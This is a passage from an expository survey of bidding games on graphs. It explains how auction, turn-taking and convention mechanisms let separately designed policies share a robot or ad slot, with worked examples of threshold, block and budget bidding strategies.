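The thresholds at *a* add up to 3/4, so there is enough money to put both policies above their thresholds. Each policy then reaches its goal whatever the other does, so both goals are met when the two run together. Only *d* satisfies both goals, so the robot must end up there, although neither designer needed to know this. If the thresholds add up to 1 or more, every division of the money leaves at least one policy without enough, and some opponent can defeat that policy.

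Suppose blue gets 0.4 and red 0.6. At *a*, blue bids 0.25 because it prefers *b*, and red bids 0 because *b* and *e* are equally good for it. Blue wins, moves the robot to *b* and pays red 0.25, which leaves blue with 0.15 and red with 0.85. At *b*, blue bids 0 because both endings suit it. Red bids 0.5, wins and moves the robot to *d*.

Neither policy meets the opposition it was built for. Blue's designer had to allow for a red policy that outbids blue at *a* and takes the robot to *e*. Blue would then have collected more than 0.25 in compensation, enough to win the next auction and reach *g*. Red's designer had to allow for a blue policy that spends its whole budget at *b* to reach *c*. In the actual run, each policy bids nothing at the one vertex where the outcome matters to the other. Red pays 0.5 for a move it could have won for almost nothing.

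The auction gives control to whichever policy needs it more at the time, which a fixed division of control may not do. If red always chose at *a* and blue always chose at *b* and *e*, red could fail wherever it sent the robot. *c* and *d* serve blue's goal equally well, so blue might well pick *c*.

Avni and colleagues also tried the method on a grid with obstacles and one-way moves. They kept the blue target in place and moved the red target among four cells. Blue's threshold was always 0.125, and red's was 0.75, 0.625, 0.75 and 0.875. The first three pairs add up to less than 1, and the robot reached both targets each time. Only the red policy had to change between these cases. The fourth pair adds up to exactly 1, so the method failed. In many cells along the successful paths, the two bids were equal and a random draw broke the tie.

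### The price of pessimism

In the guard-or-raid game, two guards did better than their guarantees. A policy can't do that when its goal is one that the robot either reaches or misses, though it can when the goals are long-run average rewards, which Almagor and colleagues study. With reach-or-miss goals, pessimism does a different kind of harm by raising the budget that each policy needs, sometimes until there isn't enough money for both.

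The second example has the same graph, but *c* is no longer a target for blue, so it is useless to both policies. Blue needs *d* or *g*, and red needs *d* or *f*. Each policy now has a threshold of 1/2 at *b*, *e* and *a*. The two thresholds at *a* add up to 1, so at most one designer can have a guarantee, even though *d* is two moves away and satisfies both.

If the designers gave each policy half the money, the worst-case calculation would lead both to bid badly. Because *b* and *e* have the same threshold, both policies bid 0 at *a*, treating the two moves as equally good. But at *b* both would send the robot to *d*, while at *e* one would send it to *f* and the other to *g*, so one of the goals is lost if the robot goes to *e*. The calculation misses this difference because it assumes that each policy faces opposition everywhere.

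Now suppose each designer assumes only that the other policy is admissible, as Brenguier and colleagues do for software components. Moving from *b* to *c* rules out the goal and moving to *d* achieves it, so no admissible policy moves to *c*. Without that move, *b* leads only to *d*, and the threshold at *b* is 0 for both policies. The threshold at *a* falls to the average of 0 and 1/2, which is 1/4. The two policies' thresholds now add up to 1/2, which is within the budget of 1. Both policies bid 1/4 at *a* to go to *b*, so it doesn't matter which wins.

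The assumption makes the designers somewhat less independent, because each now has to know something about the other's goal. But they don't need to know how the other policy works, and a change of goal often makes no difference. For example, if *g* became a target for red as well, the blue policy would still be valid.

### When a guarantee exists

Avni and colleagues prove that assuming admissibility always works if both policies have targets to reach, some reachable ending satisfies both, and no vertex offers more than two moves. Their proof first removes the moves that are useless to both policies, so that every remaining ending satisfies at least one. The two thresholds add up to 0 at an ending that satisfies both and to 1 at an ending that satisfies only one. When a vertex has two moves, the averaging rule makes its sum the average of the sums at the next two vertices. The sum therefore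 never exceeds 1, and it is below 1 wherever a path leads to an ending that satisfies both.

A third move can break this. Suppose the robot can go from one vertex directly to an ending that suits only blue, one that suits only red, or one that suits both. Each policy averages its best and worst outcomes and gets a threshold of 1/2, the same as it would without the shared ending. Assuming admissibility doesn't help, because going to the ending that suits only itself is a sensible move for each policy. For such cases, Avni and colleagues propose a contract that requires each policy to avoid those endings. The designers then have to agree on the contract in advance, which the original method was meant to avoid.

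Guarantees can also fail when a policy has to visit its targets again and again. Avni and colleagues give an example with four vertices in a row, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. The robot can go back and forth between *b* and *c*, but once it enters *a* or *d*, it can never leave. Blue must visit *a* or *c* infinitely often, and red must visit *b* or *d* infinitely often. Going back and forth between *b* and *c* would satisfy both, but blue can't rely on this because a hostile opponent could trap the robot at *d*. Blue's only safe plan is to trap the robot at *a* first, and red has the same reason to trap it at *d*.

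From *b*, blue needs more than 1/3 of the money to carry out its plan and red needs more than 2/3. Unless blue has exactly 1/3 and red exactly 2/3, one policy has enough, and if its designer planned for the worst case, it protects its own goal by ruining the other's. The same thing happens in the version of guard-or-raid where guarding can't stop a raid. Requiring the policies to be admissible doesn't prevent this either, because trapping the robot is a good way for a policy to reach its own goal.

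If the robot can get from every vertex to every other, any positive budget is enough for a policy to visit a target again and again, because it can save the money it receives for lost auctions until it can afford the moves it needs. Two policies with goals of this kind can therefore always share a robot, even if each is designed for the worst the other could do.

How hard it is to find out whether a guarantee exists depends on the graph. If no vertex offers more than two moves, a computer can calculate the thresholds in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the graph's size. On general graphs, the problem is in both NP and coNP, so a "yes" and a "no" each have a short proof that a computer can check quickly, though finding the proof may take much longer. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for general graphs was still open when Asadi and colleagues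 wrote in June 2026.

Asadi and colleagues also study a way to repair a pair of policies whose thresholds are too high. The designers give one policy permanent control of a few vertices, so it no longer has to bid there. Choosing the vertices is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. But Asadi and colleagues report that standard optimisation software solves it efficiently in practice.

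### Policies that learn to bid against each other

A designer who controls all the policies can drop the worst-case assumption and let them learn from one another. Shabadi and Mallik (2026) did this in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* with a simulated robot that feeds wandering cats on a 30 × 30 grid. Each cat has its own policy, which sees where all the cats are and bids for control of the robot for the next few steps. Bids reduce the policy's reward rather than coming out of a fixed budget. If several cats are close together, their policies have little reason to compete, since a robot on its way to one is also approaching the others.

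The score is the number of cats fed minus the number that disappear before the robot reaches them. With eight cats, the policies scored 72.5 on average when all of them paid their bids and 49.4 when only the winner paid. A single policy trained to feed all the cats scored below zero in every version. The bidding policies also worked with up to 14 cats, because the researchers could add copies of the same policy.

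When Shabadi and Mallik made bids free, all the policies overbid and the results got worse. The fixed budget in Richman's rules prevents this, since a policy that overspends early makes its rival richer. Learned policies also lack the guarantee in *Auction-Based Scheduling*. They do well against the policies they trained with, but may not reach their goals alongside one that bids differently.

### Taking turns instead of bidding

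An auction requires every policy to come with a bidding strategy. *Decoupled Planning for Multiple Omega-Regular Objectives* (Avni, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) replaces the auction with a scheduler that chooses which policy acts next without using any information about the graph or the goals.

The first example is an office robot in a corridor with four places in a row. One policy has to bring coffee to the left end, the other has to reach the right end, and both always take the shortest path. If the policies alternate and the robot starts in one of the two middle places, the first policy may keep moving it one step left and the second one step right forever, so that neither reaches its goal. Giving each policy three turns in a row would solve the problem in this corridor but not in a longer one.

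A scheduler that flips a coin before every move does better. While the robot is in the middle, each flip has an even chance of taking it to one of the ends, so the chance that it is still in the middle after ten moves is less than one in a thousand. Three turns in a row for the same policy are enough to take it from one end to the other. This will eventually happen, so both policies succeed with probability 1.

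*Decoupled Planning* proves that no fixed timetable works for every pair of policies. For any timetable, there is a pair in which each policy waits during its own turns and would move to its target only during the other's. Each would succeed alone, but together they wait forever. Random turns don't always work either. A policy might wait beside its target and step onto it only at times 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It would visit the target infinitely often if it ran alone, but when another policy also moves the robot, it can miss so many of these increasingly rare chances that it eventually stops reaching the target.

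So the designers have to rule out some policies in advance. *Decoupled Planning* calls a rule that does this a convention, and the designers agree on it before they know the graph or anyone's goal. The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis. For example, two friends who want to meet but can't contact each other can both go to the place where they usually meet. The conventions below are for graphs in which the robot can get from any vertex to any other, and what they require depends on the kind of goal.

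- If each policy has to visit its target again and again, the convention is that its expected time to the next visit, when it runs alone, must stay below some fixed limit whatever has happened before. This excludes the policy that waits for times 1, 2, 4 and 8. Any policy with finite memory is allowed.
- If each policy has to stay away from certain vertices from some point on, it secretly picks a random loop that avoids them and a route to that loop. When another policy makes a move that doesn't fit, it picks again. Eventually all the policies happen to pick the same loop and stay on it. For this, each policy must know when it was its own turn.

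A single bad turn can violate a requirement never to enter a dangerous vertex, so the policies have to communicate while the robot is running. Before each move, the policy whose turn it is receives each policy's list of safe moves and chooses one that is on every list.

Conventions work for any number of policies, and they often succeed where an auction can't guarantee success. But each designer has to trust the others to follow the convention, whereas a blue policy with enough money in an auction reaches its goal even against a saboteur. Success with probability 1 can also take a very long time. *Decoupled Planning* predicts that the time its methods need to settle will grow exponentially with the size of the system, and leaves faster methods to future work.

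### More than two bidders

A robot may well have three goals, but *Auction-Based Scheduling* covers only two, because the theory of bidding games didn't extend to more than two players. *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games: Determinacy, Equilibria, and Complexity* (Avni and Murra, 2026) provides the first results for more than two players. In its games, budgets and bids are whole numbers of coins, and the winner of each auction divides the payment equally among the other players. Fixed rules determine who wins ties and who gets any leftover coins.

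One example shows why a threshold budget is no longer enough. Player 1 has 3 of the 11 coins, wins all ties, and has to win at least one of the first two auctions. Players 2 and 3 work together to prevent this.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals start with equal budgets | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| After Player 2 wins with a bid of 4 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| One rival starts with everything | 3 | 8 | 0 |
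| After Player 2 wins with a bid of 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

In the first case, Player 3 wins the second auction with a bid of 6, and Player 1 loses. In the second case, Player 1 bids 5 and wins, and a higher opening bid by Player 2 would only have made Player 1 richer. The outcomes differ because the rivals can't combine their bids. They have 6 coins between them after the first auction in both cases, but in the second case the coins are split 4 and 2, so neither rival can outbid Player 1.

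With two players, we only need to know Player 1's share, because the opponent has the rest. Here, whether 3 coins are enough depends on how the rivals have divided theirs. According to Avni and Murra, a similar example with budgets that need not be whole numbers had ended earlier research on games with more than two players.

The designer of a policy can still plan for the worst case in these games by treating all the other policies as a single hostile coalition. Avni and Murra prove that either the policy or the coalition then has a winning strategy, provided a fixed ranking of the players settles ties at each vertex. If each of three policies can win against the other two from the same starting budgets, all three will reach their goals when they run together. Avni and Murra give an example in which one coin each is enough.

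Finding out who wins is PSPACE-hard with many players, which is much harder than with two, where the problem is in both NP and coNP. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long the calculation takes. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in this class, which includes all of NP. Few computer scientists expect a polynomial-time algorithm for one.

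The proof uses the coins to store the values of true-or-false variables in a logical formula. Each variable has two players, one for "true" and one for "false", and the auctions decide which of them gets a coin. One coalition sets some of the variables and its opponents set the others. The opponents then pick a part of the formula to challenge, and the first coalition can win the last auction only if its coins make that part true. Predicting the winner therefore means working out who would win this contest over the formula, a standard PSPACE-hard problem.

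The difficulty comes from the number of players. There are only 78 ways to divide 11 coins among three players, so a computer can easily check them all at every vertex. With 20 coins and 20 players, there are about 69 billion.

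## Two long-run bidders that bid by what they have collected

Many bidding agents have no final target to reach. An advertiser that competes for the same slot every day wants its ad to appear as often as possible over the years, and a patrol robot's policy may be designed to keep the robot in one place as much of the time as possible. Both have mean-payoff goals, which means only the long-run average counts. A cautious player can end up well above its guarantee in such games, and Almagor and colleagues worked out what two cautious players get when they play each other.

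The auctions follow the rules from the previous section, with budgets that add up to 1 and a winner who pays the loser.

### A guarantee that doesn't depend on money

Suppose two advertisers bid for one slot every day, and each day is worth 1 to the advertiser whose ad appears and 0 to the other. *A Survey of Bidding Games on Graphs* (Avni and Henzinger, 2020) explains how a hostile rival with only 1% of the money can limit an advertiser with the other 99% to half of the days.

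Suppose the advertiser has won one more day than it has lost, so its lead is 1. The rival now bids 1/200 of all the money every day. Each day the rival loses, the lead grows by 1 and the rival receives at least that amount. Each day the rival wins, the lead shrinks by 1 and the rival pays that amount. The rival's share of the money therefore always exceeds the lead divided by 200, so the lead can't reach 200, because the rival would then have more than all the money. A lead of 200 days has no effect on an average over an infinite future. If the lead falls to 0, the rival bids nothing until the advertiser is ahead again, and then resumes with a smaller bid.

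The advertiser can secure as close to half the days as it likes with any positive budget, and half is what it would get if a fair coin decided each day's winner. *Infinite-Duration Bidding Games* (Avni, Henzinger and Chonev, 2017) generalizes this to every graph where the token can get from any vertex to any other. The value a player can guarantee is the average it would get if a fair coin decided who chooses each move and both sides chose as well as they could. This value doesn't depend on the budgets, so two designers can split the money however they like and both keep their guarantees. The reach-or-miss policies in the previous section could both have guarantees only if their thresholds added up to less than 1.

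This independence from budgets requires the winner to pay the loser. *Bidding Mechanisms in Graph Games* (Avni, Henzinger and Žikelić, 2019) studies auctions in which a fraction *τ* of each bid goes to the loser and the rest leaves the game. A player who starts with a share *r* of the money then gets the value of a game with a biased coin that favours them with probability (*r* + *τ*(1 − *r*)) / (1 + *τ*). An advertiser with three quarters of the money can secure three quarters of the days if none of the bid goes to the rival, two thirds if a fifth does, and half if all of it does.

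Players must also be able to make arbitrarily small bids. *Mean-payoff and Energy Discrete-Bidding Games* (Avni and Sadhukhan, 2025) describes a game with a single indivisible coin. Under optimal play, a player averages 3/2 if it starts with the coin and 1/4 if its rival does. With divisible money, the player could guarantee about 1 in either case.

### What a move is worth

The coin gives the size of the guarantee but not the bids that achieve it. To find those bids, a designer has to know how much is at stake at each vertex. Almagor and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the token starts at a root and can move to a leaf worth 2 or to a fork. From the fork it can move to a leaf worth 1 or a leaf worth −5. Every leaf leads back to the root.

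With a fair coin, half the rounds end at the first leaf and a quarter at each of the other two. The average reward per round is ½ · 2 + ¼ · 1 − ¼ · 5 = 0, so the value of the game is 0.

The potential of a vertex is roughly the total reward that the player can expect from there until the token returns to the root, if the coin decides who moves. It satisfies

Pot(*v*) = ½ ( Pot(*v*⁺) + Pot(*v*⁻) ) + *w*(*v*) − value

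where *w*(*v*) is the reward at *v*, and *v*⁺ and *v*⁻ are the next vertices with the highest and lowest potential. The strength of a vertex is half the gap between those two:

St(*v*) = ½ ( Pot(*v*⁺) − Pot(*v*⁻) )

| Vertex | Reward | Potential | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Fork | 0 | −2 | 3 |
| First leaf | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Second leaf | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Third leaf | −5 | −5 | 0 |

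The fork is stronger than the root because losing the auction there reduces the player's reward by 6 units, compared with 4 at the root.

Suppose that money is unlimited and the player bids exactly the strength of each vertex. If it wins at the root, it pays 2 and collects 2. If it loses at the root and wins at the fork, it receives at least 2 and pays 3, so it spends at most 1 net and collects 1. If it loses both auctions, it receives at least 5 and its total falls by 5. In every case, the player pays at most one unit of money for each unit of reward it gains and receives at least one for each unit it loses.

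### Why bids fall as rewards add up

The two players' money totals 1, so the real bids have to be much smaller than the strengths. If the designer multiplied every strength by a fixed price, such as a thousandth of the money for each unit of reward, a player who had collected 1,000 units might have no money left. The opponent could then win many auctions in a row for almost nothing.

The block strategy from *Infinite-Duration Bidding Games* avoids this by lowering the price as the player collects more. It divides the player's running total of rewards into blocks of length *N*. If the total is in block number *β*, then

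bid = St(*v*) × *z*^(−*β*)

where *z* is a constant greater than 1. If *z* is 2, for example, the player halves its bids every time it enters a higher block and doubles them every time it falls back. A player who has collected less therefore bids more.

Because prices shrink geometrically as the total rises, climbing through the infinitely many blocks above a given one costs only a finite amount. Even a tiny budget covers this if the player starts high enough, so the player adds a large imaginary sum to its total before the first move. As the total falls, prices rise until a single unit of reward costs all the money in the game, so no opponent can afford to push the total down to 0. The player's actual total therefore never falls by more than the imaginary sum, and the long-run average is at least 0. To guarantee some other average *c*, the designer subtracts *c* from the reward at every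 step and uses the same strategy.

A player whose total keeps crossing the boundary between two blocks could still lose money by buying rewards at a high price and being compensated for lost ones at a low price. The designer prevents this by aiming slightly below the value of the game. In the game with leaves 2, 1 and −5, aiming for −0.1 means adding 0.1 to the reward at every step. The original construction then sets *z* to the ratio of expected gains to expected losses in a round, which is 1.475/1.225, or about 1.2. It multiplies the losses by *z* before calculating the strengths, which raises the strengths from 2 and 3 to 2.2 and 3.5. The player now gets at least 1.2 times as much money for a lost unit of reward as it pays for a new one, which covers the change of price at a boundary.

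The blocks must be at least 104 units long in this example, and a player with half the money would start as if it had already collected about 4,000 units. As the designer aims closer to the true value, *z* gets closer to 1 and the blocks become longer.

### Who wins each auction

Now let two players with different rewards use block strategies against each other. Each has its own strengths, St₁ and St₂, and its own block number, *β*₁ and *β*₂. Almagor and colleagues assume that both use the same *N* and *z*, and that Player 1 wins ties. Player 1 then wins at a vertex exactly when

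St₁ × *z*^(−*β*₁) ≥ St₂ × *z*^(−*β*₂)

Dividing both sides by St₁ × *z*^(−*β*₂) gives *z*^(*β*₂ − *β*₁) ≥ St₂/St₁, and taking logarithms gives

*β*₂ − *β*₁ ≥ log_*z* ( St₂ / St₁ )

The right-hand side is a fixed number for each vertex, so Player 1 wins if Player 2 is far enough ahead. The budgets again do not appear, because the block strategy uses only the collected rewards and always leaves its player enough money for the next bid.

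This makes the joint play much easier to analyse. Budgets can be any numbers between 0 and 1, so a bidding game has infinitely many situations, and two programs could in principle go on forever without repeating. Any claim that they do repeat therefore needs a proof. With whole coins, there are only finitely many combinations of position and budgets, so two programs that looked only at these would have to repeat eventually.

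### Why the joint play repeats

The theorem covers recurrent graphs, which is Almagor and colleagues' term for trees whose leaves all lead back to the root, like the one above. When two block strategies play each other on such a graph, the play is ultimately periodic, meaning that after finitely many moves the token repeats the same finite cycle forever. The proof has three parts.

First, the block difference *β*₂ − *β*₁ determines the whole path from the root to a leaf. The players update their block numbers only at the root, so the difference stays the same during a round and decides every auction in it. We can therefore divide the number line into intervals and assign each to one leaf. The token goes next to the leaf whose interval contains the difference at the root.

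The second part is about how the difference changes. If a path gives Player 2 more than Player 1, the gap between their totals moves in Player 2's favour, and the block difference tends to follow, though not always immediately. For example, with blocks of 10, totals of 9 and 12 give a block difference of 1. If Player 1 then collects 1 and Player 2 collects 2, the totals become 10 and 14, which are both in block 1, so the difference falls to 0 even though Player 2 gained more. The proof shows that rounding can shift the difference by at most 1 in either direction, so it can't disturb the trend for long.

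In the last interval on the right, Player 2 is far ahead. If that interval's leaf gives Player 1 more, Player 2's lead shrinks whenever it gets well inside the interval, so the lead is bounded. If the leaf gives Player 2 more and the lead ever gets far enough inside, the token returns to that leaf forever and the lead grows without bound. If the leaf gives both players the same, the lead stops changing. The same reasoning applies on the left. So the difference either stays bounded or grows without bound in one direction, and if it grows without bound, the token eventually visits only one leaf.

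The third part covers the case where the gap between the two totals stays bounded. The rest of the play depends only on this gap and the position of the lower total within its block. If all rewards are multiples of some number *q*, these two values have finitely many combinations, so one combination must eventually recur. By then both totals have risen or fallen by the same whole number of blocks, so the block difference is unchanged and the play repeats from then on.

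The proof is also an algorithm. The computer makes a list of the possible combinations and works out which one follows each. It then starts from the players' actual totals and follows the links until a combination repeats or the gap runs off. A player's payoff is its total reward over the cycle divided by the number of steps. The running time is at most proportional to

(*N*² / *q*²) × (highest balance − lowest balance)

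where the balance of a vertex is log_*z*(St₂/St₁). With blocks of 104 units and rewards in tenths, *N*²/*q*² is already more than a million. A computer can handle that easily, but the time grows with the square of the block length, and blocks get long when designers aim close to the value.

Some games have simpler cycles. If every leaf's interval contains at least three whole numbers, the token visits at most two leaves infinitely often.

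### Two students and two newspapers

In an example from Almagor and colleagues, a librarian buys at most one newspaper each week, and two students, Blue and Orange, bid to influence the choice. A first auction decides whether to buy the *New York Times*. If not, a second auction decides between the *Wall Street Journal* and no newspaper. Blue likes both papers but prefers the *Times*, Orange likes only the *Journal*, and both dislike a week without a newspaper.

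| Outcome | Blue's reward | Orange's reward | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Times* | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| *Journal* | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In the second auction both students want the *Journal*, so it doesn't matter who wins, and the library never goes without a paper, even though each designer has to allow for an opponent who would choose no newspaper out of spite. The students disagree only in the first auction, where Blue's strength is 9/8 and Orange's is 1/4. Blue wins it if Orange's block number minus Blue's is at least log_*z*(2/9).

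If *z* is 2, this limit is about −2.17, so Blue wins until Blue is three blocks ahead. With blocks of 10 units and both students starting from 0, the first fifty weeks or so are easy to follow by hand.

| Weeks | Paper | Blue's total afterwards | Orange's total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | *Times* | 30 | 0 |
| 16–20 | *Journal* | 35 | 10 |
| 21–23 | *Times* | 41 | 10 |
| 24–28 | *Journal* | 46 | 20 |
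| 29–30 | *Times* | 50 | 20 |
| 31–35 | *Journal* | 55 | 30 |

Both totals rise by 20, which is exactly two blocks, between week 20 and week 35. The play therefore repeats those fifteen weeks forever, with five issues of the *Times* and ten of the *Journal* each time.

We can find the long-run payoffs without following the auctions. Both students must collect the same total over a cycle, because otherwise the gap between them would have changed. If the cycle contains *k* weeks of the *Times* and *t* weeks of the *Journal*, Blue collects 2*k* + *t* and Orange collects 2*t*. These are equal when *t* = 2*k*. For every issue of the *Times* there are two of the *Journal*, so each student collects 4 units in 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 steps and averages 0.5. (The general formula in the paper's theorem has the ratio of visits upside down, but its worked example uses the right one.)

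The strategies in this example guarantee only that the average is not negative, but the students could have secured somewhat more. By the strength formula, Blue's bids fit a reward of −1.5 for a week without a newspaper, and Orange's bid fits −1. A fair coin would then give Blue 0.875 per round and Orange 0.25. A round takes 2.5 steps on average, so the best guarantees are 0.35 and 0.1 per step. These add up to 0.45, but the students actually share 1. The librarian can also now budget for one *Times* and two *Journals* every three weeks.

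The long-run average does not show how soon this pattern begins. In the table, Orange gets nothing for the first fifteen weeks. With blocks of 100 units and *z* = 1.2, Blue would have to get nine blocks ahead before losing an auction, and Orange would wait 450 weeks for the first *Journal*.

Almagor and colleagues also pair Blue with a third student, Red, who disagrees with Blue at both auctions. They report averages of 0.411 for Blue and 0.47 for Red, and a gap between the totals that grows without limit. If so, by their theorem, the token should eventually visit a single leaf forever. But the *Times* gives Blue 1 per step, the *Journal* gives 1/3, and a week without a newspaper is worse than either, so no single leaf gives Blue an average of 0.411. The reported figures may be averages over a finite simulation.

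### What makes the payoffs equal

Both players get the same average whenever the gap stays within limits. Almagor and colleagues call this a corollary about "fair payoffs", but equal averages need not be fair, because there is no obvious way to compare Blue's enjoyment of a newspaper with Orange's.

Suppose Orange's designer had written down the same preferences with numbers twice as large, so that a *Journal* counts as 4. Orange's total now rises twice as fast, so Orange lowers the bids sooner, and exaggerating the preference for the *Journal* makes it arrive less often. The totals are equal when 2*k* + *t* = 4*t*, or three issues of the *Times* for every two of the *Journal*. Both students then average 2/3 by the numbers their designers wrote down, but Orange gets only 1/3 in the original units.

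Halving the length of Orange's blocks would have the same effect. The original construction calculates the block length from the player's own rewards, so doubling the rewards also doubles the block length, and the choice of units no longer matters. But then two players will usually have blocks of different lengths, and their payoffs will be proportional to those lengths rather than equal.

The payoffs also depend on what each designer aims for. If both students aim for just under their best guarantees, the strategy subtracts about 0.35 per step from Blue's rewards and about 0.1 from Orange's. The students then end up equally far above their targets, provided that they still share the same *N* and *z*. The two papers always yield a combined reward of 1 per step, so Blue gets 0.625 and Orange 0.375, each 0.275 above the guarantee. This is closer to what people usually mean by a fair division,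 because both gain equally from the other not being hostile, but it still requires a common unit.

Different values of *z* cause a more serious problem because the play may never repeat, although Almagor and colleagues suggest that a modified formula for the balance covers this case. Suppose Blue uses *z* = 2 and Orange uses *z* = 3, with the same strengths and block length as before. A student whose bids fall too low starts losing the first auction and collects less than the other, relative to how fast each lowers the bids. This keeps the two bids within a fixed factor of each other, so Blue's total times log 2 stays close to Orange's total times log 3. Blue's average is therefore log 3 / log 2, or about 1.585, times Orange's. If the play repeated in a cycle, both averages would be fractions of whole numbers, and so would their ratio. But log 3 / log 2 is irrational, so there is no cycle.

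The averages still exist in this example, and are about 0.61 for Blue and 0.39 for Orange. But the periodicity theorem requires the designers to use the same *z*, and designers who work separately have no particular reason to do so. The simplest remedy is for whoever runs the auction to prescribe *N* and *z*, but that requires some of the coordination that worst-case design was supposed to make unnecessary.

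### A better reply

The newspaper outcome is not a Nash equilibrium. Suppose Blue knows Orange's program, matches Orange's bid in the first auction whenever Blue can afford it, and bids nothing otherwise. Blue wins ties, so each match buys a *Times*. Whenever Blue can't afford the match, Orange wins and pays Blue the same amount, and Orange's later bids are never higher as long as the library keeps buying newspapers. What Blue receives for each *Journal* therefore covers at least one *Times*, and Blue averages at least 0.6 instead of 0.5. Blue's original program was wasteful because it bid 9/8 when both students were in the same block and 1/4 would have been enough.

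Almagor and colleagues offer cautious play as a forecast for designers who lack the knowledge and coordination that an equilibrium requires, and they don't claim that it is stable in this sense. The librarian can make that forecast with only the two programs and a calculation that is certain to end when the programs share *N* and *z*.

This makes sense for programs that never change. But the students bid every week, and whenever Orange wins, Blue receives Orange's bid and so learns its size. After a few months, Blue's designer could probably work out the better reply without knowing anything about Orange's tastes. Almagor and colleagues leave strategies that adapt to the opponent during play for future research.

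### Why the graph has to be a tree

Every round on a recurrent graph passes through the root, so both players can regularly change their prices there. On other graphs, the token may circle in one region and never return to a given vertex. A player that waited for that return to change its price might run out of money, so it must be able to change its price elsewhere.

*Infinite-Duration Bidding Games* shows that a player can run out of money if it simply changes price whenever its total enters a new block. In one example *z* is 2, and a player near the top of a block pays 3/8 and then 1/16 for two moves. Its total rises into the next block, where prices are half as high. It then loses two auctions and receives only 1/32 and 1/4. Its total is back where it started, but it has spent about 0.44 and received about 0.28. An opponent can repeat this until the player has nothing left.

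The player can fix this by using every second block as a buffer, where it keeps the price from the last block it was in. The total must then move a long way before the price changes back, and the player earns enough on the way to cover the difference. This restores the guarantee on all graphs where the token can reach any vertex from any other. But a player's bids now depend on the past values of its total as well as the current one, and prices can change in the middle of a path. The block difference at the root no longer determines what happens next, and whether the joint play still repeats is an open question.

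The analysis is also limited to two players. Avni and Murra proved that mean-payoff games with more players and whole coins have a value when one coalition plays against the rest, so a cautious player still has a well-defined guarantee in those games. Nobody has yet worked out what happens when three cautious players meet.

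## Two long-run bidders that bid by what they have left

The block strategy lowers a player's bids as its rewards add up. A budget strategy can do this without a record of past rewards. The player bids a fixed fraction of the money it has left, which falls when it wins auctions and rises when it loses them. Avni, Jecker and Žikelić (2020) introduced this strategy in *Infinite-Duration All-Pay Bidding Games*, and Almagor and colleagues studied what happens when two players use it against each other.

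### A fixed fraction of the budget

At a vertex *v*, a player with budget *B* bids

bid = α × ( St(*v*) / St_max ) × *B*

where St(*v*) is the strength of the vertex, St_max is the largest strength in the game, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. In the daily auction for an advertising slot, the players bid at only one vertex, so an advertiser simply bids α*B*.

Every win multiplies the advertiser's budget by 1 − α. Every loss multiplies it by at least 1 + α, because the rival pays at least as much as the advertiser bid. After *W* wins and *L* losses, an advertiser that started with *B*₀ therefore has at least

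*B*₀ × (1 − α)^*W* × (1 + α)^*L*

This can't exceed 1, the total amount of money, so the losses can't run too far ahead of the wins. Taking logarithms shows that in the long run there are at most *c* losses for every win, where

*c* = −log(1 − α) / log(1 + α)

The advertiser therefore wins at least 1/(1 + *c*) of the auctions.

| α | Guaranteed share of auctions |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.369 |
| 1/4 | 0.437 |
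| 1/10 | 0.475 |
| 1/100 | 0.497 |

As α shrinks, the guarantee approaches one half, the most anyone can secure in this game. Some of the examples below use α = 1/2 and α = 1/4 because the arithmetic is easy, but a cautious designer would choose a much smaller α.

Avni, Jecker and Žikelić needed the strategy for auctions in which both players pay their bids. In those auctions, a rival that can predict the bids and wins ties can match every bid it can afford. The two payments cancel out, so it wins almost every auction at no net cost. The advertiser can prevent this by drawing each bid at random between 0 and α*B*, which again secures close to half the auctions, with probability 1. The block strategy doesn't allow this randomising because its bids don't depend on the current budget.

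### From one auction to the next

Now let both advertisers use budget strategies in the ordinary auction, where only the winner pays. If Player 1 has a share *x* of the money, it bids α₁*x* and Player 2 bids α₂(1 − *x*). Player 1 wins ties, so it wins when

*x* ≥ α₂ / (α₁ + α₂)

If Player 1 wins, it pays its bid and has (1 − α₁)*x* left. If it loses, it receives Player 2's bid and has *x* + α₂(1 − *x*), which equals (1 − α₂)*x* + α₂. Applying this rule repeatedly gives the rest of the game.

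Suppose each player starts with half the money. The table gives Player 1's budget before each auction.

| Auction | α₁ = α₂ = 1/2 | α₁ = 1/2, α₂ = 1/4 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Player 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Player 2 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.4375 | Player 1 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | 0.2188 | Player 2 |
| 5 | 0.6563 | 0.4141 | Player 1 |
| 6 | 0.3281 | 0.2070 | Player 2 |
| Limit | 2/3 and 1/3 | 0.4 and 0.2 | Alternating |

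The players end up taking turns winning, whatever fractions their designers choose. Player 1 loses only when it has less than the dividing line *τ* = α₂/(α₁ + α₂), and a loss leaves it with less than (1 + α₁)*τ*. If it wins the next auction, it has less than (1 − α₁)(1 + α₁)*τ* left, which is below *τ*, so it loses the one after that. Player 1 therefore never wins two auctions in a row after its first loss. The same argument applies to Player 2, so the winners alternate from the first time the winner changes.

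The fractions affect only how much of the money each player holds. When Player 1 bids half its budget and Player 2 bids a quarter, Player 1 ends up with 30% of the money on average but wins just as often.

The units of the rewards don't matter either, because a budget strategy divides each strength by the largest one. But under the block strategy in the newspaper game, Orange got the *Journal* less often when all the numbers in its designer's table were doubled.

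### When there is nothing to gain

The two advertisers take turns, so each averages exactly one half. This is more than the 0.369 that bidding half the budget guarantees, but a better strategy could have secured almost half even against an enemy. Exactly one ad appears each day, so the two averages add up to 1, and neither advertiser can get more than half against a rival that plays well. An advertiser protects itself by taking the slot, which is also the most harmful thing it can do to the other.

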